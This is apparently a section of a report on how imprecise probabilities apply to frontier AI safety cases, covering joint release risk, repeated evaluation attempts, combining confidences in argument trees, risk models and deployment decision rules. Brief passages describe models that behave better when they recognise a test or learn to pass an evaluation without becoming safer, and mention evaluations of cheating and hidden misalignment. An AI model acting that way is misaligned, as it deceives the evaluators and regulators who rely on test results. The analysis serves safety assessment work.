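Suppose that a company has two tools, one that finds flaws in software and one that writes programs to exploit such flaws. In this invented example, releasing either tool alone brings a 0.0005 probability of catastrophe, and releasing both brings 0.005. Each release is worth 1 unit and a catastrophe costs 1,000. The expected values are

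- either tool alone: 1 − 1000 × 0.0005 = 0.5
- both tools: 2 − 1000 × 0.005 = −3.

Each release is acceptable, so by the addition axiom the pair should be acceptable too and worth 1 unit, but it is worth −3. The separate risks sum to 0.001, while the joint risk is 0.005, which is possible only because each tool makes the other more dangerous. The twenty deployments discussed earlier posed a milder problem, since their joint risk could not exceed the sum of their separate risks.

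The axiom fails because the list of outcomes was too coarse. To repair it, we let each outcome specify what would happen under every combination of releases. Let I₁ be 1 if there would be a catastrophe with only the first tool released, and 0 otherwise. Define I₂ in the same way for the second tool and I₁₂ for both together. The separate releases are the gambles 1 − 1000 I₁ and 1 − 1000 I₂, and their sum,

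2 − 1000 I₁ − 1000 I₂,

is indeed worth 1 unit. But releasing both tools is a different gamble, 2 − 1000 I₁₂. The addition axiom holds again, and it no longer commits anybody to the joint release.

With the outcomes redefined, the assessor needs a judgement about each combination of tools, and ten tools have 1,023 combinations. Testing each tool on its own gives no upper bound on I₁₂, even if it gives strong evidence about each tool alone. The problem is harder if two companies own the tools, because each company's safety case may be correct only until the other releases its tool. The scope of a safety case should therefore state which other systems it assumes people can use.

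### Testing until a pass

A developer's decisions can also affect which results a reviewer sees. Suppose, as in the example used for dilation, that a model is dangerous with probability 0.1 and that a safe model passes an evaluation with probability 0.9. Suppose also that a dangerous model passes half the time, independently on each attempt. A pass on a single planned test then lowers the probability of danger to about 0.058.

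Now suppose that the developer may repeat the test up to ten times and reports only that the model passed. A dangerous model will manage at least one pass with probability 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.999, and a safe one almost certainly will. The report is then nearly worthless. The same pass can mean very different things:

| What the reviewer learns | Probability that the model is dangerous |
|---|---|
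| It passed the only test | 0.058 |
| It passed at least once in up to ten attempts | 0.10 |
| It failed nine times and then passed | 0.99999 |

A reviewer who treats a selected pass as a single planned test violates a condition, as does an assessor who treats two releases as separate gambles. The outcome has to include every attempt and the rule that decided which results the developer would report. If the developer discloses every attempt, its reason for stopping does not matter, provided that it decided to stop based only on those results. If the reviewer knows only that there were between one and ten attempts, the probability of danger lies between 0.058 and 0.10, and the problem is again weak evidence.

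Developers usually change the model between attempts, which complicates the calculation. If each new version were dangerous with probability 0.1 regardless of earlier results, the first version to pass would be dangerous with probability 0.058, and the earlier failures would not matter. If the versions are nearly identical and the reviewer sees only the pass, the probability is closer to 0.10. It may be higher still if the developer trained the model on the test it had failed, because a dangerous model may then learn to pass without becoming safer.

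OpenAI states in its card for Astra that it built two evaluations of how the model responds to blocked actions only after training had finished. In a third evaluation, the model can cheat by attacking a planted target. OpenAI states that it did not build training environments to match this test, although training did penalise cheating in general.

Selection can also happen inside a single test. In the AISI study by Souly and colleagues, a second model took the user's role and could rewind the conversation when the tested model's reply was a refusal or expressed suspicion. Scoring only the final branch would leave out those replies, so Souly and colleagues measured each behaviour in the last branch, in any branch and on average over all branches. Hong and colleagues used blinding for a similar purpose. They lowered one threshold for success after their trial had ended but before the analysts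 knew which participants had used language models, so nobody could have chosen the new threshold to favour either group.

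## Combining bounds through a safety argument

The claims in a safety case form a tree, with evidence supporting the lowest ones. An assessor can say how confident they are in each of these, but a regulator needs to know how confident to be in the top claim. The separate confidences are not enough to determine that, because it also depends on whether the lowest claims tend to fail together.

### Seven days to shut down a model

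Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, worked through part of a safety case about cyber misuse. They used Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and checking safety cases that Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) describe in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*. The claim they examined is that a developer will need at most seven days to detect a new type of cyberattack and take its AI system offline. Three smaller claims support it:

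- monitoring detects every new type of attack within one day
- the developer revises the safety case within five days of detecting the attack
- the system goes offline within one day of the safety case's top claim becoming false.

For illustration, Barrett and colleagues gave these claims confidences of 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 on the evidence. Each claim also depends on a linking claim about that evidence, for example that a shutdown drill resembles a real emergency. A fourth linking claim is that the three steps follow one another without delay. The linking claims have confidences of 0.8, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.8.

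Assurance 2.0 offered two ways to combine the seven numbers. The product method multiplies them, which gives about 0.17, or 0.2 after rounding. The sum of doubts method takes 1 minus each confidence as the doubt about that component, adds up the doubts and subtracts the total from 1. Here the doubts add up to 1.5, so the result is −0.5, which Barrett and colleagues round up to 0.

Barrett and colleagues then worked backwards from a confidence of 0.95 in the top-level claim. If confidence is the same for all seven components, each needs about 0.993 under either method. They consider this extremely difficult to achieve, and the seven components are only a small part of a full safety case. An argument with 100 components would need about 0.9995 for each.

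### The weakest bound that still holds

The sum of doubts is easy to derive from acceptable gambles. Call the three smaller claims F, G and H, and leave the linking claims aside. An assessor with these confidences accepts I_F − 0.6, I_G − 0.9 and I_H − 0.8, and must therefore accept their sum,

I_F + I_G + I_H − 2.3.

Suppose a single bet pays 1 unit if all three claims are true and nothing otherwise. The three separate bets together pay 3 units if all three claims are true and at most 2 units otherwise, so the single bet always pays at least I_F + I_G + I_H − 2. The assessor must therefore be willing to buy it for 0.3, which is 1 minus the sum of the doubts (0.4 + 0.1 + 0.2).

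The same judgements do not imply a lower bound above 0.3 on the probability that every claim is true. Suppose that at most one of the claims can be false, and that F, G and H are false with probabilities 0.4, 0.1 and 0.2. All three confidences are then correct, and the probability that every claim is true is exactly 0.3. The bound given by the sum of doubts is therefore the natural extension of the confidences, which is the tightest bound that they and the axioms imply.

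If the confidences are exact probabilities, there is an upper limit too, because a set of claims can't be more probable than its least probable member. What happens between the limits depends on how the failures relate:

| How the failures relate | Probability that F, G and H are all true |
|---|---|
| No two claims can be false together | 0.3 |
| The claims are independent | 0.432 |
| F is false whenever G or H is false | 0.6 |

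The sum of doubts bound holds under any dependence between the claims. The probability that at least one claim is false equals the summed doubt when no two claims can be false together. Barrett and colleagues wrongly write that the doubts add up exactly when they are independent, and they list independence among the method's assumptions. Under independence, the probability that at least one claim is false is 1 − 0.432 = 0.568, less than the summed doubt of 0.7. *Assurance 2.0* (2020), an early manifesto for the method, required independence only for the product and called the sum of doubts sound but often highly conservative. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2025) identifies the sum as the Fréchet lower bound, a standard result that needs no assumption about dependence.

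Barrett and colleagues point out that the same team and budget may serve monitoring, revision and shutdown, which is a good reason to doubt that the claims are independent. Readers who trusted their mistaken description of the two methods would then abandon both, although the sum of doubts is still valid without independence.

The probability that all seven components hold can be anything from 0 to 0.6. Because 0 is only the lower probability, it is not evidence that the shutdown would fail. The seven-day claim could be true even if one of its supports is false, for instance if detection took two days and revision took three. Barrett and colleagues assume that every support is necessary. Without that assumption, the upper probability of the seven-day claim is 1, though a safety case depends mainly on the lower probability.

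With better evidence, the developer gains little by assuming independence and can leave that assumption out. Seven components at 0.993 give 0.951 by the sum of doubts and 0.952 by the product, which assumes independence.

### Conditional confidences

Bloomfield and Rushby found that the product is exact in this example for a different reason. The developer revises the safety case within five days *of detection*, so the second claim already supposes that detection has happened, and the third supposes that the first two steps are complete. For any claims at all,

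*P*(F, G and H) = *P*(F) × *P*(G | F) × *P*(H | F and G).

Multiplying the confidences requires no judgement about independence if they are the three factors on the right. Bloomfield and Rushby first multiply each claim's confidence by that of its own linking claim, then multiply the three results (0.48, 0.81 and 0.56) to get about 0.218. This calculation leaves out the linking claim about delays. Including it would bring the figure back to 0.17.

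The same step works for a credal set. If the three factors are at least 0.6, 0.9 and 0.8 under every distribution in the set, their product is at least 0.432 under every distribution. An assessor who can defend conditional bounds therefore gets 0.432 instead of 0.3. But they must have assessed each claim assuming the earlier ones are true. As Barrett and colleagues themselves note, confidence from a routine shutdown drill would not be enough, because staff in a real attack may be under pressure to keep the system online.

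Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend the sum of doubts or the product for general use. Both produce very low confidence values near the top of an argument tree, and neither depends much on the argument's shape. They now choose a formula according to how the smaller claims support the larger one. In their comparison, three claims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8 give 0.55 by the sum of doubts, 0.612 by the product, 0.85 by an average, and 0.997 if each claim is an independent argument for the same conclusion.

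This wide spread shows that the result depends heavily on the choice of formula. Every formula except the sum of doubts adds a judgement about how the claims relate, and that judgement needs evidence like any other. A low bound may accurately reflect how little the assessor has stated.

### Two arguments for the same claim

A developer can also support one claim with two arguments, either of which would be enough on its own. In an example by Bloomfield and Rushby, testing gives 95% confidence that a program contains no unreachable code, and static analysis, which examines the code without running it, gives 90%. If the two arguments fail independently, both fail with probability 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so confidence rises to 99.5%. If the assessor doesn't know how the failures are related, static analysis may fail whenever testing does, so the assessor can claim only the 95% that testing gives.

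| Doubts of 0.05 and 0.10 | Independent | Nothing assumed about dependence |
|---|---|---|
| Both claims must be true | 0.855 | at least 0.85 |
| Either argument is enough | 0.995 | at least 0.95 |

Independence makes little difference in the first row, but in the second it cuts the remaining doubt from 0.05 to 0.005. The effect grows with the strength of the arguments. Two arguments with doubts of 0.001 each leave a doubt of one in a million if they are independent, and possibly one in a thousand if they are not.

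Bloomfield and Rushby allow for uncertainty about independence by multiplying the result by the assessor's confidence that the arguments are diverse enough. With a confidence of 0.9, they get 0.995 × 0.9, or about 0.895. This seems too pessimistic, because it is lower than the 0.95 that testing supports alone, and discovering that the two arguments share a weakness would not make testing worse. If testing and static analysis keep their confidences whether or not they are independent, the result is at least

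0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.9905.

For frontier AI, the likeliest shared weakness is that models may behave better when they recognise a test. Suppose that two arguments each have a doubt of 0.05, of which 0.01 comes from a flaw that would defeat both, and that they otherwise fail independently. The probability that both fail is

0.01 + 0.99 × (0.04/0.99)² ≈ 0.0116.

This is more than four times the 0.0025 that full independence would give. A third argument with the same flaw lowers the figure only to about 0.0101, and adding more arguments cannot bring it below 0.01, so the developer would do better to investigate the flaw. An assessor who knows only that the flaw's probability is *at most* 0.01 should report a range for the joint failure, from 0.0025 to 0.0116.

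Anthropic rated hidden and pervasive misalignment "very unlikely" based on four lines of evidence, two supporting "unlikely" and two supporting "somewhat unlikely". If "unlikely" meant a doubt of 0.1 and "somewhat unlikely" a doubt of 0.3, and the four lines were independent, the combined doubt would be 0.1² × 0.3² = 0.0009. Without any assumption about dependence, it could be as high as 0.1, more than a hundred times greater.

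A second argument can also limit the damage when the main one is wrong. In the three-outcome example, the judgements imply that the probability of catastrophe is at most 0.005. Suppose a reviewer has 0.95 confidence in the argument behind this bound. By Bishop and colleagues' formula for a doubtful claim, the overall bound is

0.95 × 0.005 + 0.05 × 1 ≈ 0.055.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a version of this sum with a separate estimate of the risk if the main argument is wrong. If a cruder argument bounds that risk at 0.02, the overall bound falls to about 0.0058. A developer may therefore gain more from a modest fallback argument than from further work on the main one.

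### Counterexamples, and soundness first

In a study for NASA, *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) tested 12 published methods by altering the worked examples that came with them. Some of the results were implausible. They concluded that such methods need further validation before anyone relies on them to decide whether an argument justifies putting a critical system into service.

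Bloomfield and Rushby recount several of the counterexamples. In one, 19 of 20 claims have high confidence and one has very low confidence, yet confidence in the conclusion stays high. In another, two claims with confidences of 0.95 and 0.5 average 0.725, but splitting the first into ten smaller claims at 0.95 each raises the average to about 0.909. In a third, the conclusion depends on a complete list of hazards, yet when confidence in the list drops from 99.9% to 0.01%, confidence that the system is safe falls only from about 90% to 86%.

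The sum of doubts passes two of these tests if the conclusion requires every claim to be true. Confidence in the conclusion then can't exceed confidence in the weakest claim, so a doubtful hazard list or a single bad claim out of 20 lowers it. Splitting a claim still changes the result, but in the cautious direction, from 0.45 with the two original claims to 0 with the eleven claims after the split. The result falls because the new calculation leaves out the assessor's judgement about the undivided claim. An assessor who still has 0.95 confidence in that claim can keep that bound alongside the ten new ones, and natural extension then gives 0.45 again.

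Bloomfield and Rushby answer the counterexamples by requiring reviewers to check that the argument is sound, and to resolve objections, which Assurance 2.0 calls defeaters, before anyone calculates confidence in it. An argument is sound if the evidence justifies the claims at the bottom and each step follows. A hazard list with 0.01% confidence would fail this review, so no one would calculate a misleading figure from it.

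A weighted average of confidences can hide a claim that passed review but is much weaker than the others. Bloomfield and Rushby consider a case with two hazards, which they divide into three parts: the first hazard alone, the second alone, and everything else. The parts carry 60%, 30% and 10% of the risk, and confidence in them is 0.9, 0.95 and 0.8, so the weighted average is 0.905. This average is correct if exactly one of the three situations will arise and each confidence applies to its own situation. A frontier developer is more likely to claim that no catastrophe will come from biological misuse, cyberattacks or misalignment. All three parts of that claim must be true, so with the same confidences its probability is at most 0.8 and could be as low as 0.65.

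Bloomfield and Rushby also advise caution with absolute numbers. Barrett and colleagues report that Bloomfield and Rushby would use such numbers mainly for less critical systems and to compare arguments or find where more work would help. In a revised version of their report, Bloomfield and Rushby (2026) still recommend their method only as an additional tool. Practitioners are more sceptical. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, in which 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods and one had a positive view.

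Comparisons need less precision than a final verdict, but they can also depend on the method. Barrett and colleagues asked which of two objections to investigate first: that earlier attacks had gone unnoticed for weeks, or that managers might resist a shutdown. By the product method, answering the first would raise confidence in the seven-day claim from 0.17 to 0.25, and answering the second only to 0.20. By the sum of doubts, confidence stays at 0 in both cases, so that method cannot rank the objections. Ranking them requires either independence or conditional confidences.

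### Distributions and sets in a risk model

An alternative to an argument tree is a model of how harm would come about. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, estimate the harm from AI-assisted cyberattacks from four factors: the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes per year, the probability that an attempt succeeds at every step, and the damage from a successful attempt. Experts give a most likely value and a confidence interval for each parameter, then discuss and revise their estimates. The modellers fit probability distributions to these estimates. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer then repeatedly draws random values from the distributions and calculates the resulting harm.

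The output is a distribution of harm, which gives the probability that a year's damage will exceed a given amount. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that the difficulty of reaching high confidence in a top claim partly applies to their own method, but they believe that intervals and simulation make high confidence possible.

How much simulation can help depends on whether the errors in the estimates are independent. In an invented example, four parameters multiply to give $10 million of expected damage a year, and the 90% interval for each parameter spans a factor of ten from bottom to top, centered on the estimate on a logarithmic scale. If the distributions are lognormal (bell-shaped on that scale) and independent, errors in different parameters partly cancel, and the 90% interval for the damage runs from $1 million to $100 million. If the assessor instead treats each interval as a firm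 range and assumes nothing about dependence, the damage runs from $100,000 to $1 billion. The upper figure would be right if one mistake, such as underrating the AI model's abilities, had made all four estimates too low.

Fitting a distribution also adds assumptions that the experts did not state. Suppose an expert says that the damage from a successful attack has a 90% chance of lying between $1 million and $50 million, a 5% chance of being lower and a 5% chance of being higher. A lognormal distribution that fits this has an expected value of about $14 million. But the expert has not said how bad the worst 5% of attacks could be. If the largest possible loss is $100 billion, the set of all distributions that fit the statement has an upper expected value of about $5 billion. For catastrophic risk, the shape of this tail may matter more than anything the expert said, and choosing a lognormal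 curve fixes that shape without evidence. A modeller who wants a narrower range should ask the expert about the tail.

One could use sets throughout such a model by building a credal network. An ordinary Bayesian network is a graph in which each variable's probabilities depend on the variables with arrows pointing to it. A credal network replaces those probabilities with credal sets. The calculation with a shared flaw was a small example, with arrows from the flaw to both arguments and a range of 0 to 0.01 for the flaw's probability. A larger network would also produce ranges. It might give 2% to 30% for the probability that damage exceeds $1 billion, instead of a single figure of 10%. As in a Bayesian network, missing arrows express judgements of independence, which the modeller has to defend.

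The amount of computation needed depends on the structure of the model. In a plain product of positive factors, the result rises with every factor, so two calculations are enough, one with all the lowest values and one with all the highest. This takes much less computation than simulation. In a general credal network, calculating bounds after new evidence is NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every large network. With 40 separate ranges, checking every combination of end points would take about a trillion calculations, although specialised algorithms can often avoid most of them. A developer could also use ranges only for the few probabilities that have little evidence and a large effect on the result. Five such ranges would require 32 runs of an ordinary Bayesian network.

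## Deciding on deployment with a range of probabilities

A credal set gives each option a range of expected values, but the company still has to choose. Suppose that deploying a model has value 1 − 1000 I_C and holding back has value 0, where C is the event that the model *would* cause a catastrophe if the company deployed it. Defined this way, C doesn't depend on what the company chooses. The assessor's judgements about incidents put the probability of C between 0 and 0.005, so the expected value of deployment ranges from −4 to 1.

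Deployment breaks even when the probability of catastrophe is 0.001. If the company had a single probability, it should deploy if that probability were lower and hold back if it were higher. The credal set contains probabilities on both sides of 0.001, so this rule does not settle the choice.

### Four rules for choosing

Chandler, in *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp*, defines several rules for choosing with a credal set. Under four of them, an option is permissible if it meets the following condition:

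- Worst-case rule: no rival has a higher lowest expected value.
- Interval dominance: the option's highest expected value is at least as great as the lowest expected value of every rival.
- Maximality: for each rival, some member of the set gives the option at least as high an expected value as that rival.
- E-admissibility: some member of the set gives the option at least as high an expected value as all its rivals.

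Under the worst-case rule, the company must hold back, because 0 is better than −4. The other three rules permit both options, because deployment is better than holding back at some probabilities in the range, such as 0, and worse at others, such as 0.005.

Maximality and E-admissibility agree when there are two options but can differ when there are more. *Decision Making under Uncertainty using Imprecise Probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) compares decision rules on six gambles about a coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.28 and 0.7. The table applies the four rules to these gambles.

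| Option | Heads | Tails | Expected value | Rules that permit it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 1.12 to 2.80 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 2 | 0 | 4 | 1.20 to 2.88 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 2.28 to 2.70 | interval dominance, maximality, E-admissibility |
| 4 | 0.5 | 3 | 1.25 to 2.30 | none |
| 5 | 2.35 | 2.35 | 2.35 | worst-case, interval dominance, maximality |
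| 6 | 4.1 | −0.3 | 0.93 to 2.78 | interval dominance |

The worst-case rule selects option 5, which is not the best option at any probability in the range. Option 2 beats it when the probability of heads is below about 0.41, and option 3 beats it when that probability is above 0.35. E-admissibility therefore excludes option 5, but maximality permits it because no other single option beats it across the whole range.

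Interval dominance seems too weak for a safety decision. Option 1 is better than option 6 at every probability in the range, yet the rule permits option 6. This happens because the rule compares the best case for one option with the worst case for another, as if the coin could have a different bias for each.

In the earlier limited-release example, whether the set was convex affected which options E-admissibility permitted. Convexity makes no difference under the worst-case rule, because adding averages of a set's distributions to the set never changes an option's lowest expected value.

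### Two bets that someone might refuse

Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that no acceptable rule for choosing with a set exists, and that rational people must therefore have single probabilities. In his example, your probability for an event H ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, and someone offers you two bets in quick succession:

- Bet A loses $10 if H happens and wins $15 otherwise.
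- Bet B wins $15 if H happens and loses $10 otherwise.

You know in advance that both offers are coming, you care only about money, and your opinion about H doesn't change. Accepting both guarantees a gain of $5, so Elga considers it irrational to refuse both. Someone with a single probability never has to refuse both, because A is worth accepting if the probability of H is below 0.6 and B if it is above 0.4. With the range, A has an expected value between −$5 and $12.50, and B between −$7.50 and $10. A permissive rule such as E-admissibility makes each bet optional on its own, so it seems to allow you to refuse both.

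Elga considers several ways to prevent this. You could bet as if your probability were the midpoint of the range, 0.45, but it's hard to see why evidence too thin to support that probability should fix the exact price you must pay for a bet. You could narrow your range after refusing A, but your refusal is not evidence about H. You could also plan ahead, or judge whole sequences of choices. Elga replies that someone who has refused A and someone who was never offered it face the same choice about B, with the same consequences in every respect they care about, so rationality should not require different answers from them.

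The argument fails against the worst-case rule, as Elga (2012) conceded in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. Someone following the rule would refuse each bet if they considered it alone, but not if they looked ahead. If they accept A, they will also accept B, because the two bets together guarantee 5, whereas A alone could have an expected value of −5. If they refuse A, they will refuse B too and end up with 0. They will therefore accept A, since they are choosing between a certain 5 and 0.

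Chandler proves that the worst-case rule always leads people to accept at least one of the bets if they are sure, among other things, that they will choose rationally the second time, remember their first choice and keep the same opinion about H. Even under these conditions, the other three rules can permit them to refuse both.

Mahtani (2016), in *Imprecise Probabilities and Unstable Betting Behaviour*, objects that people with imprecise opinions cannot predict their own choices in this way. Someone asked to pay $0.45 for a bet that returns $1 if it rains on a distant New Year's Day may accept on a whim and could just as easily have refused. Mahtani thinks such instability is typical of imprecise opinions. A person who doesn't know how they will respond to B cannot use that response to decide about A.

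In *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, Bradley and Steele (2014) instead reject Elga's assumptions about rationality as too strong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they defend rules that merely permit refusing both bets, and point out that Elga's argument, if valid, could be adapted to show that no goods are ever incommensurable. Their reply is persuasive about what rationality allows, but a regulator would still want to avoid giving up a guaranteed gain.

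### From two bets to a series of releases

Releases of AI systems can have the same structure as the two bets. Suppose a company has one tool that finds flaws in software and another that repairs them, and let H be the event that attackers adopt new tools faster than defenders. Releasing the first tool loses 10 units if H is true and gains 15 otherwise, while releasing the second gains 15 if H is true and loses 10 otherwise. A regulator who used the worst-case rule to judge each release separately would refuse both, although releasing both is certain to gain 5 units. Companies should therefore be able to submit related releases as one proposal.

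Joint approval is safe only if both releases take place. If the company released the first tool and then delayed the second, the public would bear the risk that the second was supposed to offset. The regulator could prevent this by requiring the company to release both tools on the same day.

Mahtani's objection is weaker against a regulator than against an individual. A regulator can publish its decision rule and bind itself to follow it, which makes its later decisions predictable even if its opinion about H is imprecise. It may also value consistency with its precedents, unlike the person in Elga's example, who cares only about money.

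Most series of releases do not resemble Elga's bets. Each of the twenty deployments discussed earlier is a loss if it causes a catastrophe, and no combination of them guarantees a gain. Releases are also usually months apart, so new evidence can arrive between them, whereas Elga assumes none does. A regulator that refuses each of several similar releases therefore gives up no certain gain, and Elga's argument does not show that the regulator has made a mistake.

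### Keeping a plan after new evidence

Elga raises another problem with sequences in his errata, which is that the worst-case rule sometimes requires people to give up value to avoid relevant information. In the earlier example of dilation, the assessor would launch the model without a test, for an expected value of 0.05 units, but would refuse to launch after either test result. An assessor who foresees this should be willing to give up as much as 0.05 units to prevent the test.

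Infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning and decision-making developed by Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel, avoids this problem. It is meant for agents in a world too complex for any of their models to describe fully. A hypothesis can specify some features of the world and leave the rest open, so it assigns each policy a convex set of probability distributions instead of a single one. A policy is a complete plan that says what to do after every possible series of observations. The agent chooses the policy with the best worst-case expected value, so it applies the worst-case rule to whole plans.

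In the dilation example, launching gains 1 unit if the model is safe and loses 8.5 if it is dangerous, and a dangerous model passes the test with an unknown probability *r*. There are four plans:

| Plan | Expected value | Lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Launch whatever the result | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Launch only after a pass | 0.81 − 0.85*r* | −0.04 |
| Launch only after a fail | 0.09 − 0.85(1 − *r*) | −0.76 |
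| Never launch | 0 | 0 |

The best plan is to launch whatever the result. An agent who updated each distribution by Bayes' theorem would abandon this plan once the result came in. Infra-Bayesian updating prevents this by taking into account the results that did not occur. For each distribution, it keeps the part consistent with the observation, without first rescaling it to add up to 1, and adds a constant for the value the plan would have had under the other results.

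Suppose the model passes the test. For a given *r*, launching contributes 0.81 − 0.85*r*, and the constant for the counterfactual case, in which the model fails, is 0.09 − 0.85(1 − *r*). Their sum is 0.05 for every *r*. Refusing to launch contributes 0 and leaves only the constant, which can be as low as −0.76. The agent therefore launches, as planned. A final rescaling puts the values on a standard scale without affecting the choice.

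By the same calculation, the agent should launch after a fail, even though the probability of danger may then be as high as 0.53. The agent would find it hard to justify this to a regulator by describing what would have happened if the model had passed. The problem arises because the set includes probabilities under which a fail is a sign of safety. If the assessor can show that *r* is at most 0.5, launching only after a pass has a lowest expected value of 0.385 and becomes the best plan. The developer should therefore find out how dangerous models behave on a test before relying on the result.

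The main lesson for a safety case is to choose a plan before testing and publish it. Infra-Bayesianism also has results about agents that learn to do nearly as well as if they had known the correct hypothesis from the start. Like similar results in ordinary learning theory, these help little when one mistake can be irreversible, because an agent cannot learn about catastrophes by trial and error.

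### A ceiling on the upper probability

A regulator could permit a deployment only if the upper probability of catastrophe is below a fixed ceiling. When every deployment has the same payoffs, this rule can match the worst-case rule, and here it does if the ceiling is set at the break-even point of 0.001. The assessor's upper bound of 0.005 is five times too high. To meet the ceiling, the company would need evidence that a contained incident has probability at most 0.01 instead of 0.05, or that a catastrophe is at most a fiftieth as likely as a contained incident instead of a tenth.

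Nuclear regulators have long used numerical targets. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation has two for the total frequency of accidents at a site that would kill 100 or more people, immediately or eventually. The frequency should be below the "basic safety level" of 1 in 100,000 per year. If it is also below the "basic safety objective" of 1 in 10 million per year, inspectors usually need not press for further improvements. Inspectors use these targets to guide their judgement, and neither is a legal limit.

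British law requires an operator to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP), even after it has met a target such as the basic safety level. Since *Edwards v National Coal Board* in 1949, this has meant taking any precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

What ALARP requires also depends on which probability one uses. Suppose a safeguard costs 2 units and halves the probability of a catastrophe that would cost 1,000, and that "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit. At a probability of 0.001, the benefit is 0.5, so the safeguard costs four times its benefit and the company may leave it out. At 0.005, the benefit is 2.5, which exceeds the cost, so the company must install it. A regulator that wants ALARP to be cautious should calculate the benefit from the upper probability.

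Under Regulatory Guide 1.174, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission assesses the risk of changes to a plant by comparing mean values with numerical guidelines. The mean is a single number, averaged over a distribution for the unknown frequency of accidents. Nuclear targets are therefore not necessarily limits on the upper probability of a credal set. A frontier AI regulator that applied a nuclear target to an upper probability would be imposing a stricter rule than the nuclear one.

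Two major texts on frontier AI give no figure for acceptable probability. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (2025) defines a catastrophic risk partly by the size of the harm, for instance more than 50 deaths or serious injuries in a single incident. The risk must also be "foreseeable and material". Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI (2025), developers define their own tiers of risk, mainly in terms of what a model can do. They may include estimates of risk, but the code sets no common ceiling for them. The sample objective by Buhl and colleagues contains a number, but only as an illustration.

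A numerical ceiling would be harder to reinterpret after the fact than a requirement that safeguards be "sufficient". But it does not account for the benefits of deployment, and a company can evade it by splitting up a risky programme, as in the example of the twenty deployments.

### Who gains from the width of the set

Under a ceiling or the worst-case rule, a developer gains by leaving pessimistic distributions out of the set, and a regulator that wants to avoid blame for a disaster gains by adding them. Under the more permissive rules, a developer can also gain by making the set wider:

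| Probability of C | Expected value of deployment | Worst-case rule | Other three rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.0005 | 0.5 to 1 | deploy | deploy |
| 0 to 0.005 | −4 to 1 | hold back | either |
| 0.002 to 0.005 | −4 to −1 | hold back | hold back |

A developer whose evidence supports the range in the last row could not deploy under any of the rules. If it claimed to be less sure and extended the range down to 0, three of the rules would let it deploy. A deployment rule should not reward ignorance in this way, so regulators have a strong reason to prefer the worst-case rule.

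That rule still rewards unjustified confidence. Feakins and colleagues use the term "paper safety" for safety cases that rubber-stamp a conclusion. They also discuss Greenblatt's criticism that safety cases make people reason worse and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A published ceiling could make both problems worse, because the developer would know in advance which bound it had to reach.

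The width of the set should come from judgements that others can check. A developer that wants to exclude a distribution should have to identify the judgement that excludes it and the evidence for that judgement. In the running example, the distribution that prevents deployment gives N, S and C the probabilities 0.945, 0.05 and 0.005. The developer could exclude it by lowering the upper bound on S with new incident data, or by lowering the ratio of C to S with a study of how staff contain incidents.

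A regulator that wants to widen the set should also have to give its reasons. For instance, it could argue that the incident logs come from users who do not resemble future users, and then say how much this weakens the bound on S. If it only had to say that worse distributions are possible, it could always insist on a vacuous set. The lowest expected value of deployment would then be −999, and no company could satisfy the worst-case rule.

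Where evidence cannot settle a choice, such as the value of *s* in the imprecise beta model, the regulator should make that choice in advance. It should also have the bounds set by people whose pay and careers do not depend on the deployment decision.

Each side could also argue for its own set of probabilities. Clymer and colleagues suggested that regulators review "risk cases" alongside safety cases. Feakins and colleagues object that authorities such as Britain's Ministry of Defence have examined risk cases and rejected them, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases rather than complement them. OpenAI's requirement for a dissenting report is a more limited way to get a second opinion on the bounds. An opponent may exaggerate as much as the developer does, so the decision-makers would still have to examine the evidence for each bound.

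### Paralysis, licence and the single number

A critic may say that a range of probabilities is useless to a board that has to decide, because it either leaves the board unable to choose or lets it choose whatever it likes. The philosopher Williamson argues the first. For a coin of unknown bias, a bet on heads and a bet on tails both have expected values from 0 to 1, and nothing in the set favours either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this is no flaw, because sets of probabilities are meant to represent options that people cannot compare. This reply defends sets as a description of belief, but the board still needs a decision rule.

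A serious objection to the three permissive rules is that they allow too much. If the lower probability of catastrophe is 0, all three permit the deployment even when the upper probability is 0.9. Developers will seldom have evidence that a model has at least a one in a thousand chance of causing a catastrophe, so in practice these rules would almost never forbid a deployment with the payoffs in this example.

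The worst-case rule avoids being too permissive, but it may block nearly all deployments. This may be acceptable in a safety case because the developer already bears the burden of proof. If the evidence does not rule out a probability of catastrophe at which deployment would do more harm than good, the developer has not yet shown that it should deploy.

This argument assumes that holding back is safe. Suppose instead that holding back a defensive tool could leave hospitals open to attack, with an expected loss of between 0 and 5 units. The lowest expected value of holding back is then −5, compared with −4 for deployment, so under the worst-case rule the company should deploy. Developers have an incentive to exaggerate the dangers of delay, so a regulator should demand the same standard of evidence for those dangers as for the dangers of deployment.

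A single probability avoids both paralysis and licence, but somebody has to choose it. Troffaes calls any particular probability in the range "necessarily arbitrary" when there is no information beyond the bounds. Spreading belief evenly over the range still requires a choice, because the average again depends on the scale. An even spread from 0 to 0.005 has an average of 0.0025, at which the company should not deploy. If the spread is even on a logarithmic scale, from one in a million to 0.005, the average is about 0.0006, and the company should deploy. Readers of a safety case that reported only one of these averages would not see that the decision depended on the choice of scale.

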